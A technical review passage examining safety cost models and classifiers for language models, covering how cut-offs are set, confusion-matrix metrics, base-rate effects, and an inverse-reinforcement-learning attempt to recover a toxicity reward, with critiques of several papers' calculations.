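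Their toy case has a very safe response with its cost C₁ fixed at −0.9, and a safe but slightly worse one with cost C₂. There are N comparisons in which labellers judged the second more harmful, and K label terms marking it as safe. The part of the loss that depends on C₂ is

−N log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K log σ(−C₂)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

N/K = σ(C₂) × (1 + e^(C₂ − C₁))

For C₂ to settle at 0.1, N/K must be 0.525 × 3.72, or 1.95, which Pandit and colleagues round to 2. The algebra is right, but C₂ already reaches zero when N/K is 1.73. If every possible pair of the K responses is used, N/K is (K − 1)/2, which is 1.5 for four responses and 2 for five. The safe response therefore crosses zero at five responses.

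This result depends on the toy case counting one label term per response. The loss in Dai and colleagues' paper instead includes a sign term for both responses in every pair. Each comparison that raises C₂ therefore also adds a label term that lowers it, and N/K stays at 1 however many responses there are. The solution is then C₂ = −0.45, halfway between the very safe response and the boundary. More generally, under this loss, comparisons with safer responses cannot push a safe response's cost past zero as long as the safer responses have negative costs.

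The toy case also holds C₁ fixed at −0.9, whereas real training could fit both the comparisons and the labels by lowering it. If C₁ were −3, it would take 10.5 comparisons per label term to push a safe response across the cut-off, and if C₁ could fall without limit, the response would never cross. A real network cannot adjust each score independently, so some tension between the terms may remain, but the toy case does not show that this tension pushes safe responses across the cut-off.

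A second numerical example in the paper reverses the roles of the two responses. Pandit and colleagues calculate a loss of 12.2 for a safe response scored at −0.92 and an unsafe one at 2.61, and conclude that the loss penalizes a model that has scored the pair correctly. They treat y_w as the safe response, but in Dai and colleagues' formula it is the more harmful one. With the roles corrected, the loss is 0.44.

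The cost model does make the kind of mistake Pandit and colleagues describe, whatever the cause. It gave a positive cost to a reply telling a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. They attribute such errors partly to sensitivity to keywords. They trained their own cost model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe instead of on comparisons, and they acknowledge that yes-or-no labels don't capture how harmful a response is.

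### Llama 2's two cut-offs

Meta also combined comparisons with safety labels in 2023, when it trained the safety reward model for its Llama 2 chatbots. In 18 per cent of the safety pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in 47 per cent and both unsafe in 35 per cent, so in 82 per cent of the pairs the comparison could not show where the boundary between safe and unsafe lay.

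Adding a loss term based on the labels raised recall (sensitivity) for unsafe responses from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent, at a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a raw score of zero. Pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent, so the new term had mostly moved scores relative to the cut-off, with little effect on their order within pairs. Meta might have gained some of that recall by keeping the old model and raising its cut-off. Recall also doesn't measure how many more safe responses the new model flagged.

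Meta used a much lower cut-off, 0.15, when it trained the chatbots. The reward for a response came from the safety model if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it came from a separate helpfulness model. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cut-off had a recall of 0.55 and a precision (the share of flagged responses that are unsafe) of 0.89. For every 100 unsafe responses, it would catch 55 and wrongly flag about 7 safe ones.

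Low recall mattered less here because the safety model scored every response to a tagged prompt. The cut-off was meant to catch unsafe responses to prompts that had looked harmless. A false alarm would replace a good answer's helpfulness score with a very low safety score, and could teach the chatbot to avoid such answers. If a score of 0.15 really meant a 15 per cent chance of being safe, the cost rule would imply that Meta considered a false alarm 5.7 times as bad as a miss. For a filter that is the last check before a user sees the response, a miss would more likely be the worse error.

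### Boundaries that depend on the prompt or the policy

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, obtain a meaningful zero without asking for separate safety labels. Labellers choose the best of several responses but can also reject them all. The model gives rejection a score of zero, so the probability that a labeller picks response i is

e^(R_i) / (1 + the sum of e^(R_j) over all the responses)

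where R is a response's score and the 1 represents rejection. Labellers are more likely to accept a response with a positive score than to reject it. The option exists under every prompt, so it also removes the arbitrary offsets between prompts. But zero marks whatever labellers find acceptable for that particular prompt. If they tolerate ruder replies to a hostile message, two replies that both score zero may not be equally toxic.

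Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing such data. Suppose, in the simplest case, that each prompt has one response and labellers reject 10 per cent of responses. If the developer resamples the data so that half the responses are rejections, every score falls by the logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and many acceptable responses end up below zero.

Even a well-placed zero cut-off can be too lenient when a system generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, because that response's score is often an overestimate. Rho and Lee therefore raise the cut-off with the number of responses. They collect scores on hard prompts, where the language model rarely writes anything acceptable, and set the cut-off so that the chance of all N responses scoring below it equals the chance of one response scoring below zero. If 90 per cent of responses score below zero, the cut-off for 32 responses must be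 higher than 99.7 per cent of scores.

A test of this approach used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. Picking the best of 32 responses with a cut-off of zero accepted 210 unacceptable responses across 1,000 prompts. Two rounds of 16 with the raised cut-offs accepted 63, while average quality fell from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

An organisation may also want to move the cut-off when its rules change. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input along with the response. One part of its training loss uses safe and unsafe labels. Another compares scores for the same response under a strict and a lenient version of a rule, so that the model learns how strictness should affect the score. The model's F1 score, which combines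 precision and recall, was 94.6 per cent on one benchmark with configurable rules and 75.8 per cent on another.

### Cut-offs for how much better a response is

Some labellers also record how strongly they prefer one response to another, for example on a seven-point scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Llama 2's developers used such ratings to set margins by hand, requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn cut-offs that divide the possible gaps into seven ranges, one for each rating.

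Suppose the positive cut-offs are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the score gap is 2, which falls in the range for a rating of +2. Because the model allows for variation between labellers, it gives +2 a probability of σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2), or 35 per cent. The probability of +3 is 27 per cent, and most of the rest is split between +1 and 0.

These cut-offs apply only to differences between scores. They cannot be used to flag single texts, because a gap of 2 can separate a good response from a mediocre one or a toxic response from a worse one.

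The work allows a comparison between cut-offs learned together with the scores and cut-offs fitted afterwards. Joint learning needs a safeguard because the scores and cut-offs can otherwise grow without limit. Once the model puts every training example in the correct range, multiplying them all by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this growth by adding a penalty on large cut-offs.

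Afsharrad and colleagues trained a model's scores and cut-offs together. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact rating 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one point 72.5 per cent of the time. They also trained three models with older losses, froze the scores and then fitted cut-offs. The best of these predicted the exact rating 16.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing among the seven ratings, and came within one point 48.7 per cent of the time. They conclude that fitting cut-offs afterwards cannot match joint training. But the older models had also learned different scores, so the gap may come from the scores as much as from the cut-offs. A cleaner test would freeze the jointly trained scores and refit only the cut-offs.

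Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted the training ratings by one point to imitate labellers who are consistently too generous or too harsh. Even with every rating shifted, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original data. They explain that the learned cut-offs move to compensate for the bias. But RewardBench tests only which response scores higher, so it cannot detect cut-offs that have moved to the wrong place.

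## Sensitivity, specificity and the rest of the confusion matrix

A cut-off sorts texts into flagged and unflagged, and human labels sort them into toxic and non-toxic. The confusion matrix counts the texts in each of the four combinations. Pandit and colleagues report an unusually lopsided matrix, which is a good example of how the standard measures differ.

They compared two models on 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF test data, 534 labelled unsafe and 466 labelled safe. "The older model" below is the Safe RLHF cost model, and "the newer model" is their own, which they trained on the Safe RLHF training data for this test. The label here is "unsafe" instead of "toxic", and each model flags responses with a high cost.

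| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged (true positives, TP) | 534 | 526 |
| Unsafe but not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 0 | 8 |
| Safe but flagged (false positives, FP) | 422 | 22 |
| Safe and not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 44 | 444 |

The older model caught every unsafe response but also flagged nine in ten safe responses. The standard measures are all calculated from these four counts. The last column shows the results for a filter that flags everything.

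| Measure | Formula | Older model | Newer model | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 9.4% | 95.3% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 55.9% | 96.0% | 53.4% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 57.8% | 97.0% | 53.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 54.7% | 96.9% | 50% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 71.7% | 97.2% | 69.6% |

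### What each measure hides

Accuracy depends on the mix of safe and unsafe responses. If 950 of the 1,000 responses had been unsafe, the older model would have scored 95.5 per cent with the same error rates.

F1 leaves out true negatives. The older model's 71.7 per cent is only two points more than flagging everything would have scored, so it is a weaker result than it might appear.

Balanced accuracy weights the two classes equally and puts the older model close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. A model that got 54.7 per cent of each class right would have the same score and would also be useless, but its mix of errors would be different.

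The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the flags and the labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the flags are unrelated to the labels. The older model gets 0.23 and the newer one 0.94. MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, so a model can't get a high value by doing well on only one class. Like balanced accuracy, it doesn't show whether the errors are misses or false alarms.

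AUROC here is the share of unsafe–safe pairs in which the unsafe response gets the higher cost. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a confusion matrix may constrain it very little. The older model gave the unsafe response the higher cost whenever the safe one fell below the cut-off, which covers 44/466 of the pairs. In the other pairs, both responses were above the cut-off and their order is unknown, so the older model's AUROC could be anything from 0.09 to 1. For the newer model, the same reasoning gives a range from 0.94 to just under 1.

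The area under the precision–recall curve also covers all cut-offs, but its chance level is the share of positive texts, so a high value can be less impressive than it looks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer specifies, on 970 prompts, 720 of them harmful. Jev's area under the curve was 0.997, but a random ranking would have scored about 0.74. At a cut-off of 0.5, Jev still blocked 24 of the 250 safe prompts.

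### Swapping the positive class

The choice of positive class is a convention, but it changes several of the results. If "safe" is the positive class, the older model has 44 true positives, 422 false negatives, no false positives and 534 true negatives. Sensitivity and specificity swap, becoming 9.4 and 100 per cent respectively. F1 falls from 71.7 to 17.3 per cent, while accuracy, balanced accuracy and MCC stay the same. The newer model's F1 falls only slightly, from 97.2 to 96.7 per cent, because it does well on both classes.

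Some papers report macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, which removes the choice. The older model's is 44.5 per cent.

In their main comparison, Pandit and colleagues had both models classify 1,000 responses from a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF, and calculated precision with "safe" as the positive class. The older model classified 94 responses as safe, and human experts agreed about 86 of them, a precision of 91.5 per cent. The newer model classified 786 as safe, and the experts agreed about 714, or 90.8 per cent. The older model's precision was slightly higher, but it correctly identified at most 12 per cent of the safe responses, since there were at least 714 of them. It also passed eight unsafe responses, so its sensitivity was not perfect here, as it had been on the other test.

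### Why the older model's developers reported much higher accuracy

Pandit and colleagues ran the test themselves on both the older model and the replacement they were proposing, and the older model scored far below what its developers had found. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model on labelled prompts and responses and held out a tenth of the data for testing. They report a sign accuracy of 95.62 per cent, which is ordinary accuracy with the cut-off at zero. Dai and colleagues give the same figure for the cost model from their first round of training, and between 84 and 86 per cent for the later ones.

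Sign accuracy was well above the first model's pairwise accuracy of about 74 per cent. This may be partly because the annotation rules required every safe response to rank as less harmful than every unsafe one. A model that labels responses correctly will therefore also rank a safe response against an unsafe one correctly, but ranking two safe or two unsafe responses requires finer distinctions.

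The mix of safe and unsafe responses cannot explain the drop in accuracy from 95.6 per cent in Ji and colleagues' test to 57.8 per cent in Pandit and colleagues' test. About 57 per cent of the responses in the smaller BeaverTails release were unsafe. With that mix, the error rates in Pandit and colleagues' test would give an accuracy of 61 per cent. Even if every error in Ji and colleagues' test had been a false alarm, specificity would still have been about 90 per cent.

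Noisy labels cannot explain the gap between the models either, because the newer model matched 97 per cent of the labels in the same test. Some labels are bound to be debatable, since annotators agreed with one another on 82 per cent of safety labels in the larger BeaverTails release.

The scores may all have shifted together. The cost model produces its score at the marker that ends the text, so a test script that formats the text differently could raise every cost. The examples in Pandit and colleagues' paper are consistent with this. The older model's scores there run from 0.59, for a list of ways to pass the time at an airport, to 0.99, for a refusal to suggest a good place to commit a murder. Both responses are harmless, so their scores should be negative, or below 0.5 if the printed scores are costs passed through the logistic function.

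A uniform shift in the scores, which a new cut-off would correct, can't fully explain the errors, because the ranking is also wrong. A response about smuggling information past surveillance, which people had labelled unsafe, scored 0.84, below the refusal, so no cut-off classifies both correctly. Pandit and colleagues blame sensitivity to keywords, which would explain why a refusal that mentions harming someone scored high. That sensitivity doesn't explain the developers' much better results, since their test prompts were also meant to provoke unsafe answers.

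The responses may also differ from those the older model was trained on. From the second round, Dai and colleagues added prompts that researchers had written to break the current chatbot, and sign accuracy dropped by 11 points even though they had retrained the cost model. If Pandit and colleagues ran the first release on responses from later rounds, its accuracy could plausibly have dropped by more. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also warns that the first release may give inaccurate evaluations because of how the data are distributed.

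*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) reports a later check by other researchers, with results closer to the developers' figures. The first release agreed with human volunteers about harmlessness on 87 of 100 responses. Allowing for the small sample, the underlying rate is probably between 79 and 92 per cent. These researchers also had a stake in the result, because they used the model as the judge in their own experiments, and it isn't clear that they asked it for yes-or-no verdicts on single responses. Even so, the 422 false alarms among 466 safe responses seem more likely to come from this test's set-up or data than to reflect the older model's usual error rate.

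### When unsafe texts are rare

Sensitivity describes only unsafe texts and specificity only safe ones, so neither changes with the mix as long as the texts within each class stay alike. Precision does. If a share π of the texts is unsafe,

precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

If 1 per cent of 10,000 texts are unsafe, the newer model, at its error rates, would catch about 98 or 99 of the 100 unsafe texts. It would also flag 4.7 per cent of the 9,900 safe ones, or about 467. Only 17 per cent of the flagged texts would be unsafe.

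| Share of texts that are unsafe | Precision | F1 | MCC | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.4% | 96.0% | 97.2% | 0.94 | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 81.7% | 0.81 | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| 1% | 17.4% | 29.6% | 0.40 | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but at 1 per cent prevalence it is lower than the 99 per cent a developer would get by flagging nothing. Balanced accuracy doesn't change at all, so it doesn't show that most of the flags are now false alarms.

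The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4.7 to about 1 per cent to bring precision up to 50 per cent at this prevalence without losing sensitivity. The rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, because many of the prompts in the Safe RLHF data were meant to provoke unsafe responses, and safe replies to such prompts are probably harder to recognise. A developer would have to measure specificity on ordinary traffic to find out.

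### Estimating the true rate from the flags

Researchers often report the share of a chatbot's responses that a classifier flags as if it were the share that are toxic. With 1 per cent unsafe texts, the newer model would flag 5.7 per cent, nearly six times too many. The flagged share q is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for disease screening:

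π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the newer model this is (0.0566 + 0.9528 − 1) / (0.9850 + 0.9528 − 1), or 0.01, the correct share.

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.938 for the newer model and 0.094 for the older one. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share therefore moves the estimate by 1.1 points with the newer model and by 10.6 points with the older one.

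Uncertainty about the error rates makes the corrected estimate even less reliable. Suppose the older model flags 92 per cent of a new collection. With its measured specificity of 9.4 per cent, the correction gives an estimate of 15 per cent unsafe. But that specificity was estimated from 466 safe responses and could plausibly be anywhere from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent. Across that range, the estimate runs from −13 to 36 per cent, so the flags give almost no information about how much of the collection is unsafe. For the newer model, the corresponding range around an estimate of 15 per cent would be 13 to 17 per cent.

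The newer model also gives unreliable estimates of the share of unsafe texts when they are rare enough. If it flags 5.7 per cent of a collection, the plausible values of its specificity give estimates from −1.5 to 2.6 per cent. Measuring a share near 1 per cent would require many more labelled safe texts to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

The correction also assumes that the researcher measured sensitivity and specificity on samples chosen at random or by their true labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a check on samples chosen by the classifier's output instead. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to classify responses as safe or unsafe. To validate it, they drew 100 responses it had classified as unsafe and 100 it had classified as safe, and two of the researchers labelled all 200 without seeing its classifications. Its classifications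 matched theirs on 93 per cent of the responses. Of its 14 errors, 13 were unsafe responses it had classified as safe.

Sensitivity in this sample is 99/112, or 88 per cent, but that figure depends on the sample containing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. The share of unsafe responses within each group, 99 per cent of the flagged and 13 per cent of the unflagged, does not. If the judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses from the same source, about 99 of the flagged responses and about 117 of the other 900 are unsafe. The true unsafe rate is then close to 22 per cent, more than twice the 10 per cent flagged, and the judge's sensitivity is only 46 per cent.

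### How many toxic texts a test needs

A measured sensitivity is a share of a sample, so it comes with a margin of error. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p among n texts, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The test set used by Joselowitz and colleagues had 250 toxic sentences. A classifier that caught this many of 250 toxic texts would have these intervals:

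| Toxic texts caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 225 of 250 | 90.0% | 85.7% to 93.1% |
| 246 of 250 | 98.4% | 96.0% to 99.4% |
| 250 of 250 | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

In the middle row, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 4 per cent, so the number of toxic texts that get through could vary more than sixfold. Even with a perfect score, the miss rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent. When two classifiers run on the same texts, examining the texts they classify differently is more informative than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

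The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that the test set is easier than the texts the classifier will be used on. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried a range of cut-offs on two prompt sets: AdvBench, which has 520 blunt instructions to do something harmful, and XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe ones that look similar. Jev's probability of harm averaged 0.98 for the AdvBench prompts, 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts and 0.14 for the safe ones.

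| Cut-off | AdvBench prompts blocked | Unsafe XSTest prompts blocked | Safe XSTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 517 of 520 (99.4%) | 181 of 200 (90.5%) | 24 of 250 (9.6%) |
| 0.9 | 510 of 520 (98.1%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) | 1 of 250 (0.4%) |

The higher cut-off removes nearly all the false alarms and lowers sensitivity on AdvBench by only 1.3 points, but it lowers sensitivity on the unsafe XSTest prompts by 15 points. When the two sets are pooled, sensitivity falls from 96.9 to 91.8 per cent. This drop represents neither set well, and it understates the loss on XSTest because 72 per cent of the harmful prompts come from AdvBench.

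These counts are for the classifier alone. The classifier sat in front of a language model that also refused some prompts. At a cut-off of 0.5, the whole system answered 2 of the AdvBench prompts and 15 of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and it refused 27 of the safe ones. The best cut-off depended on the measure: Jev's F1 for harmful prompts peaked at a cut-off of 0.60, and the whole system's macro-F1 peaked at 0.74. The researchers searched for the best cut-offs and measured the peak scores on the same prompts, so those scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

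### Purpose-built safety classifiers

Developers can also flag harmful text with a purpose-built classifier. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests several on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. It reports each classifier's AUROC and its sensitivity at a cut-off that allows false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless prompts. The last column below shows the precision calculated from that sensitivity and false alarm rate, assuming 1 per cent of prompts are harmful.

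| Classifier | AUROC | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms | Precision if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% | 48% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% | 23% |

ShieldGemma's AUROC looks respectable, but at this cut-off it misses 70 per cent of the harmful prompts. AUROC counts every pair of a harmful and a harmless prompt equally, whereas a strict cut-off depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. ShieldGemma evidently scored some harmless prompts higher than most of the harmful ones. Two simple detectors that Llorente-Saguer built from the internal activations of language models also had high average AUROCs, 0.982 and 0.975, but their sensitivities at 1 per cent false alarms were only 80 and 71 per cent.

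The 1 per cent cut-off depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring of the 750 harmless prompts, so a few unusual prompts could noticeably change these sensitivities. The prompts were all single messages in plain English, with no attempt to disguise the request.

The two cost models can't be added to this table because they judge responses instead of prompts, and Pandit and colleagues report the newer model's errors at only one cut-off, where it wrongly flags 4.7 per cent of safe responses. The newer model also learned from yes-or-no labels rather than preferences, and is effectively a safety classifier.

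*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* compares the older cost model with Llama Guard 4, a purpose-built classifier, on the same 100 responses. The cost model agreed with the volunteers on 87 of them, compared with 82 for Llama Guard 4, 89 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and 91 for GPT-4o. With so few responses, a five-point gap is too small to rank the cost model above Llama Guard 4. But the sample is large enough to show that the cost model, which dates from 2023, was not drastically worse than the other models, and this again fits poorly with a specificity of 9.4 per cent.

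Pandit and colleagues also used WildGuard as a second check on chatbots they had trained. For the one trained with the original Safe RLHF method, human evaluators judged 114 of 200 responses safe, and WildGuard classified 106 as safe. Misses and false alarms cancel out in these totals, so WildGuard and the evaluators could have disagreed on as few as 8 responses or as many as 180.

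## Measuring agreement with a reference reward model

Auditors usually can't check their inferences about what a language model was rewarded for, because the original reward model is private. Joselowitz and colleagues could check theirs against the toxicity classifier that had supplied the reward. Two of their four recovered reward models came from failed training runs, so the experiment also shows what agreement figures look like when there is almost nothing to recover.

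### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for an agent that already behaves optimally.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since the agent could never have earned more by acting differently. A method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell favoured simple rewards by adding a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states.

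In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights are unknown. For text, the features might be the number of insults or polite phrases. The max-margin method looks for weights that put the expert's average reward as far as possible above that of every policy in a comparison set. It limits the overall size of the weights, because otherwise doubling them all would double this margin. The algorithm then finds a policy that maximises reward under the new weights, adds it to the comparison set and repeats until the margin falls below a small threshold.

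Suppose a developer's reward penalised only insults. Before training, the language model averaged 0.7 insults and 0.1 polite phrases per reply. After training, it averages 0.1 insults and 0.9 polite phrases, because polite replies happen to contain fewer insults. These are changes of −0.6 and +0.8. If the squared weights must sum to at most 1, the margin between the average reward before and after training is widest with weights of −0.6 for insults and +0.8 for polite phrases. The recovered reward explains the change in behaviour, but it gives less weight to insults than to politeness, which the original reward ignored.

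### The recovery experiment

Joselowitz and colleagues first tried the method on a toy task. They fine-tuned a small language model on 500 short sentences that describe someone or something with an adjective, half of them with toxic adjectives. The model then completed 500 such sentences with 151 toxic adjectives, 217 non-toxic ones and 132 that were on neither the toxic nor the non-toxic list. Next, they trained it with a reward of about +0.5 for a non-toxic adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one. After this training, 499 of its 500 adjectives were non-toxic.

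A reward recovered from this change classified the original 500 sentences with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.92. Those figures correspond to 229 correct answers out of 250 in one class and 167 out of 250 in the other, an accuracy of 79 per cent. It isn't clear which class is which, because Joselowitz and colleagues interpret the high recall in one place as an ability to recognise non-toxic outputs and in another as an ability to recognise toxic ones. Either way, the recovered reward misclassified about a third of one class, even though the task was very simple and the training had worked almost perfectly.

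The main experiment used the 70-million-parameter (70M) and 410-million-parameter (410M) models from Pythia, a family of open language models designed for interpretability research. Both had already been fine-tuned for one epoch on Anthropic's HH data. Joselowitz and colleagues trained them further with PPO, using the toxicity classifier as the reward.

To recover the reward, they took a frozen language model and trained one linear layer on top of it:

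R(o) = w · h(o) + b

Here h(o) is the list of numbers the frozen model uses to represent a text o, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. They repeated the procedure for runs in which reinforcement learning had barely changed the toxicity of the outputs. They call the reward models from these runs "poor" and the others "good".

The description of the training examples is ambiguous. According to the method section, the non-toxic examples come from the language model after reinforcement learning and the toxic ones from the model before it. The training details instead describe batches of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, the size of the labelled Jigsaw training set, and use the phrase "perfect demonstrations". If the good reward models learned from Jigsaw comments sorted by human label, they are closer to ordinary toxicity classifiers than to rewards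 recovered from behaviour.

There is some reason to suspect this of the 410M model. On RealToxicityPrompts, reinforcement learning cut the 70M language model's rate of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent, but it cut the 410M model's rate only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent. That is a very small change to recover a reward from, yet the 410M good model was the most accurate of the four.

### The max-margin loss

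Let o⁺ be the non-toxic text in a pair and o⁻ the toxic one, and let x be the gap between their scores, R(o⁺) − R(o⁻). The loss that Joselowitz and colleagues give is

loss = −x if x is above 0, and −2x if x is below 0

With a penalty factor of 2, if the non-toxic text scores 3 and the toxic one scores 1, the gap is 2 and the loss is −2. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −2 and the loss is 4. Training therefore pushes twice as hard on a pair in the wrong order. In the main experiment, the penalty factor was 5 for the 70M model and 10 for the 410M model, and each model's minimum margin was equal to its penalty factor.

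Once a model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, widening the gap further barely lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. A standard max-margin loss stops falling when the gap reaches the required size. With the formula above, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Once the total loss is negative, doubling every weight doubles it and so lowers it further, which means the size of the scores depends partly on the learning rate and on when training ends.

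Like the Bradley–Terry loss, the formula depends only on the difference between scores, so it does not determine the zero point. Because the sentences have no prompts, shifting the cut-off by a single amount can correct this.

Joselowitz and colleagues saw the effects of this freedom when they kept the reward model from each of 60 training epochs. Eight versions of the 70M good model had an F1 above 0.80 but scored sentences very differently. Some gave non-toxic sentences large positive rewards, while others gave toxic sentences large negative ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength because the range of rewards might reflect different human preferences. That seems too generous, since the versions differ because the loss leaves the level and scale of the scores open, and no group of people with different views about toxicity was involved.

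Patel and colleagues later tried to narrow the range of possible rewards by emphasizing pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence.

### Results against the human labels

The test set had 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic comments, and each model flagged the comments it scored below zero. Joselowitz and colleagues report the sensitivities and specificities in the table. The counts and accuracies follow from those rates and the number of comments in each class.

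| Recovered model | Toxic comments flagged | Sensitivity | Non-toxic comments flagged | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M good | 125 | 50.0% | 2 | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410M good | 238 | 95.2% | 65 | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| 70M poor | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 410M poor | 46 | 18.4% | 6 | 97.6% | 58.0% |

The two good models make opposite mistakes. The 70M model misses half of the toxic comments but flags almost no harmless ones, while the 410M model catches nearly all the toxic comments but flags a quarter of the harmless ones.

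The main text of the paper (first posted in 2024, published in 2025) gives higher accuracies for the good models than the table does, 84.15 and 88.52 per cent. Calculating accuracy from the sensitivities and specificities gives the table's lower figures. Neither of the higher figures corresponds to a whole number of correctly classified comments out of 500.

The main text also gives the 410M model an F1 of 86.19 per cent. No single run on a balanced test set could produce both that F1 and an accuracy of 88.52 per cent, because the lowest possible F1 at that accuracy is 87.0 per cent. The figures may be averages over several runs or may come from a different set of texts. The abstract's "up to 85% accuracy" is closer to the 410M model's 84.6 per cent than to 88.52 per cent.

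### Moving the cut-off

Using zero as the cut-off for both good models could explain part of the contrast between them. Joselowitz and colleagues published the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores for toxic and non-toxic comments, which is enough to test this roughly.

The class means appear to be swapped. As printed, toxic comments have the higher mean in both models, but according to the accompanying discussion, the 410M model gives them large negative scores. With the order corrected, the 70M model's mean score is 1.07 for toxic comments (standard deviation 4.89) and 11.06 for non-toxic ones (standard deviation 5.78). The average toxic comment therefore scores above the cut-off of zero, which is why the model misses so many of them.

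If the scores in each class are normally distributed, a cut-off of 5.6 flags 82 per cent of the toxic comments, because it is 0.93 standard deviations above their mean score ((5.6 − 1.07)/4.89 = 0.93). It leaves 83 per cent of the non-toxic comments unflagged, because it is 0.94 standard deviations below their mean score.

The 410M model's scores average −18.63 for toxic comments (standard deviation 9.65) and 7.10 for non-toxic ones (standard deviation 9.55), so its cut-off needs to move in the other direction.

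| Model and cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 70M good at 0, reported | 50.0% | 99.2% |
| 70M good at 0, estimated | 41% | 97% |
| 70M good at 5.6, estimated | 82% | 83% |
| 410M good at 0, reported | 95.2% | 74.0% |
| 410M good at 0, estimated | 97% | 77% |
| 410M good at −5.7, estimated | 91% | 91% |

With the cut-off at zero, the estimates are within three points of the reported figures, except for the 70M model's sensitivity, which is nine points too low, so that model's scores evidently aren't quite normally distributed. The new cut-offs use statistics from the test comments, so a developer who tuned them on the training set would probably do slightly worse.

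Even so, most of the contrast between the two error profiles disappears. The 70M model no longer looks unable to detect half of all toxic comments, and the 410M model no longer looks prone to false alarms. The 410M model still separates the classes better, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.91 for the 70M model under the same approximation.

The cut-off matters even more for the 70M poor model. Its scores average about 406 for one class and 407 for the other, with standard deviations of about 1, so a cut-off of zero flags no comments and gives the reported sensitivity of 0 per cent, however well or badly the model ranks them. If the printed order of the classes is right, the toxic comments score lower, the AUROC is about 0.80, and a cut-off of 406.8 gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 73 per cent. If the order is swapped here too, the toxic comments score higher and the AUROC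 is about 0.20.

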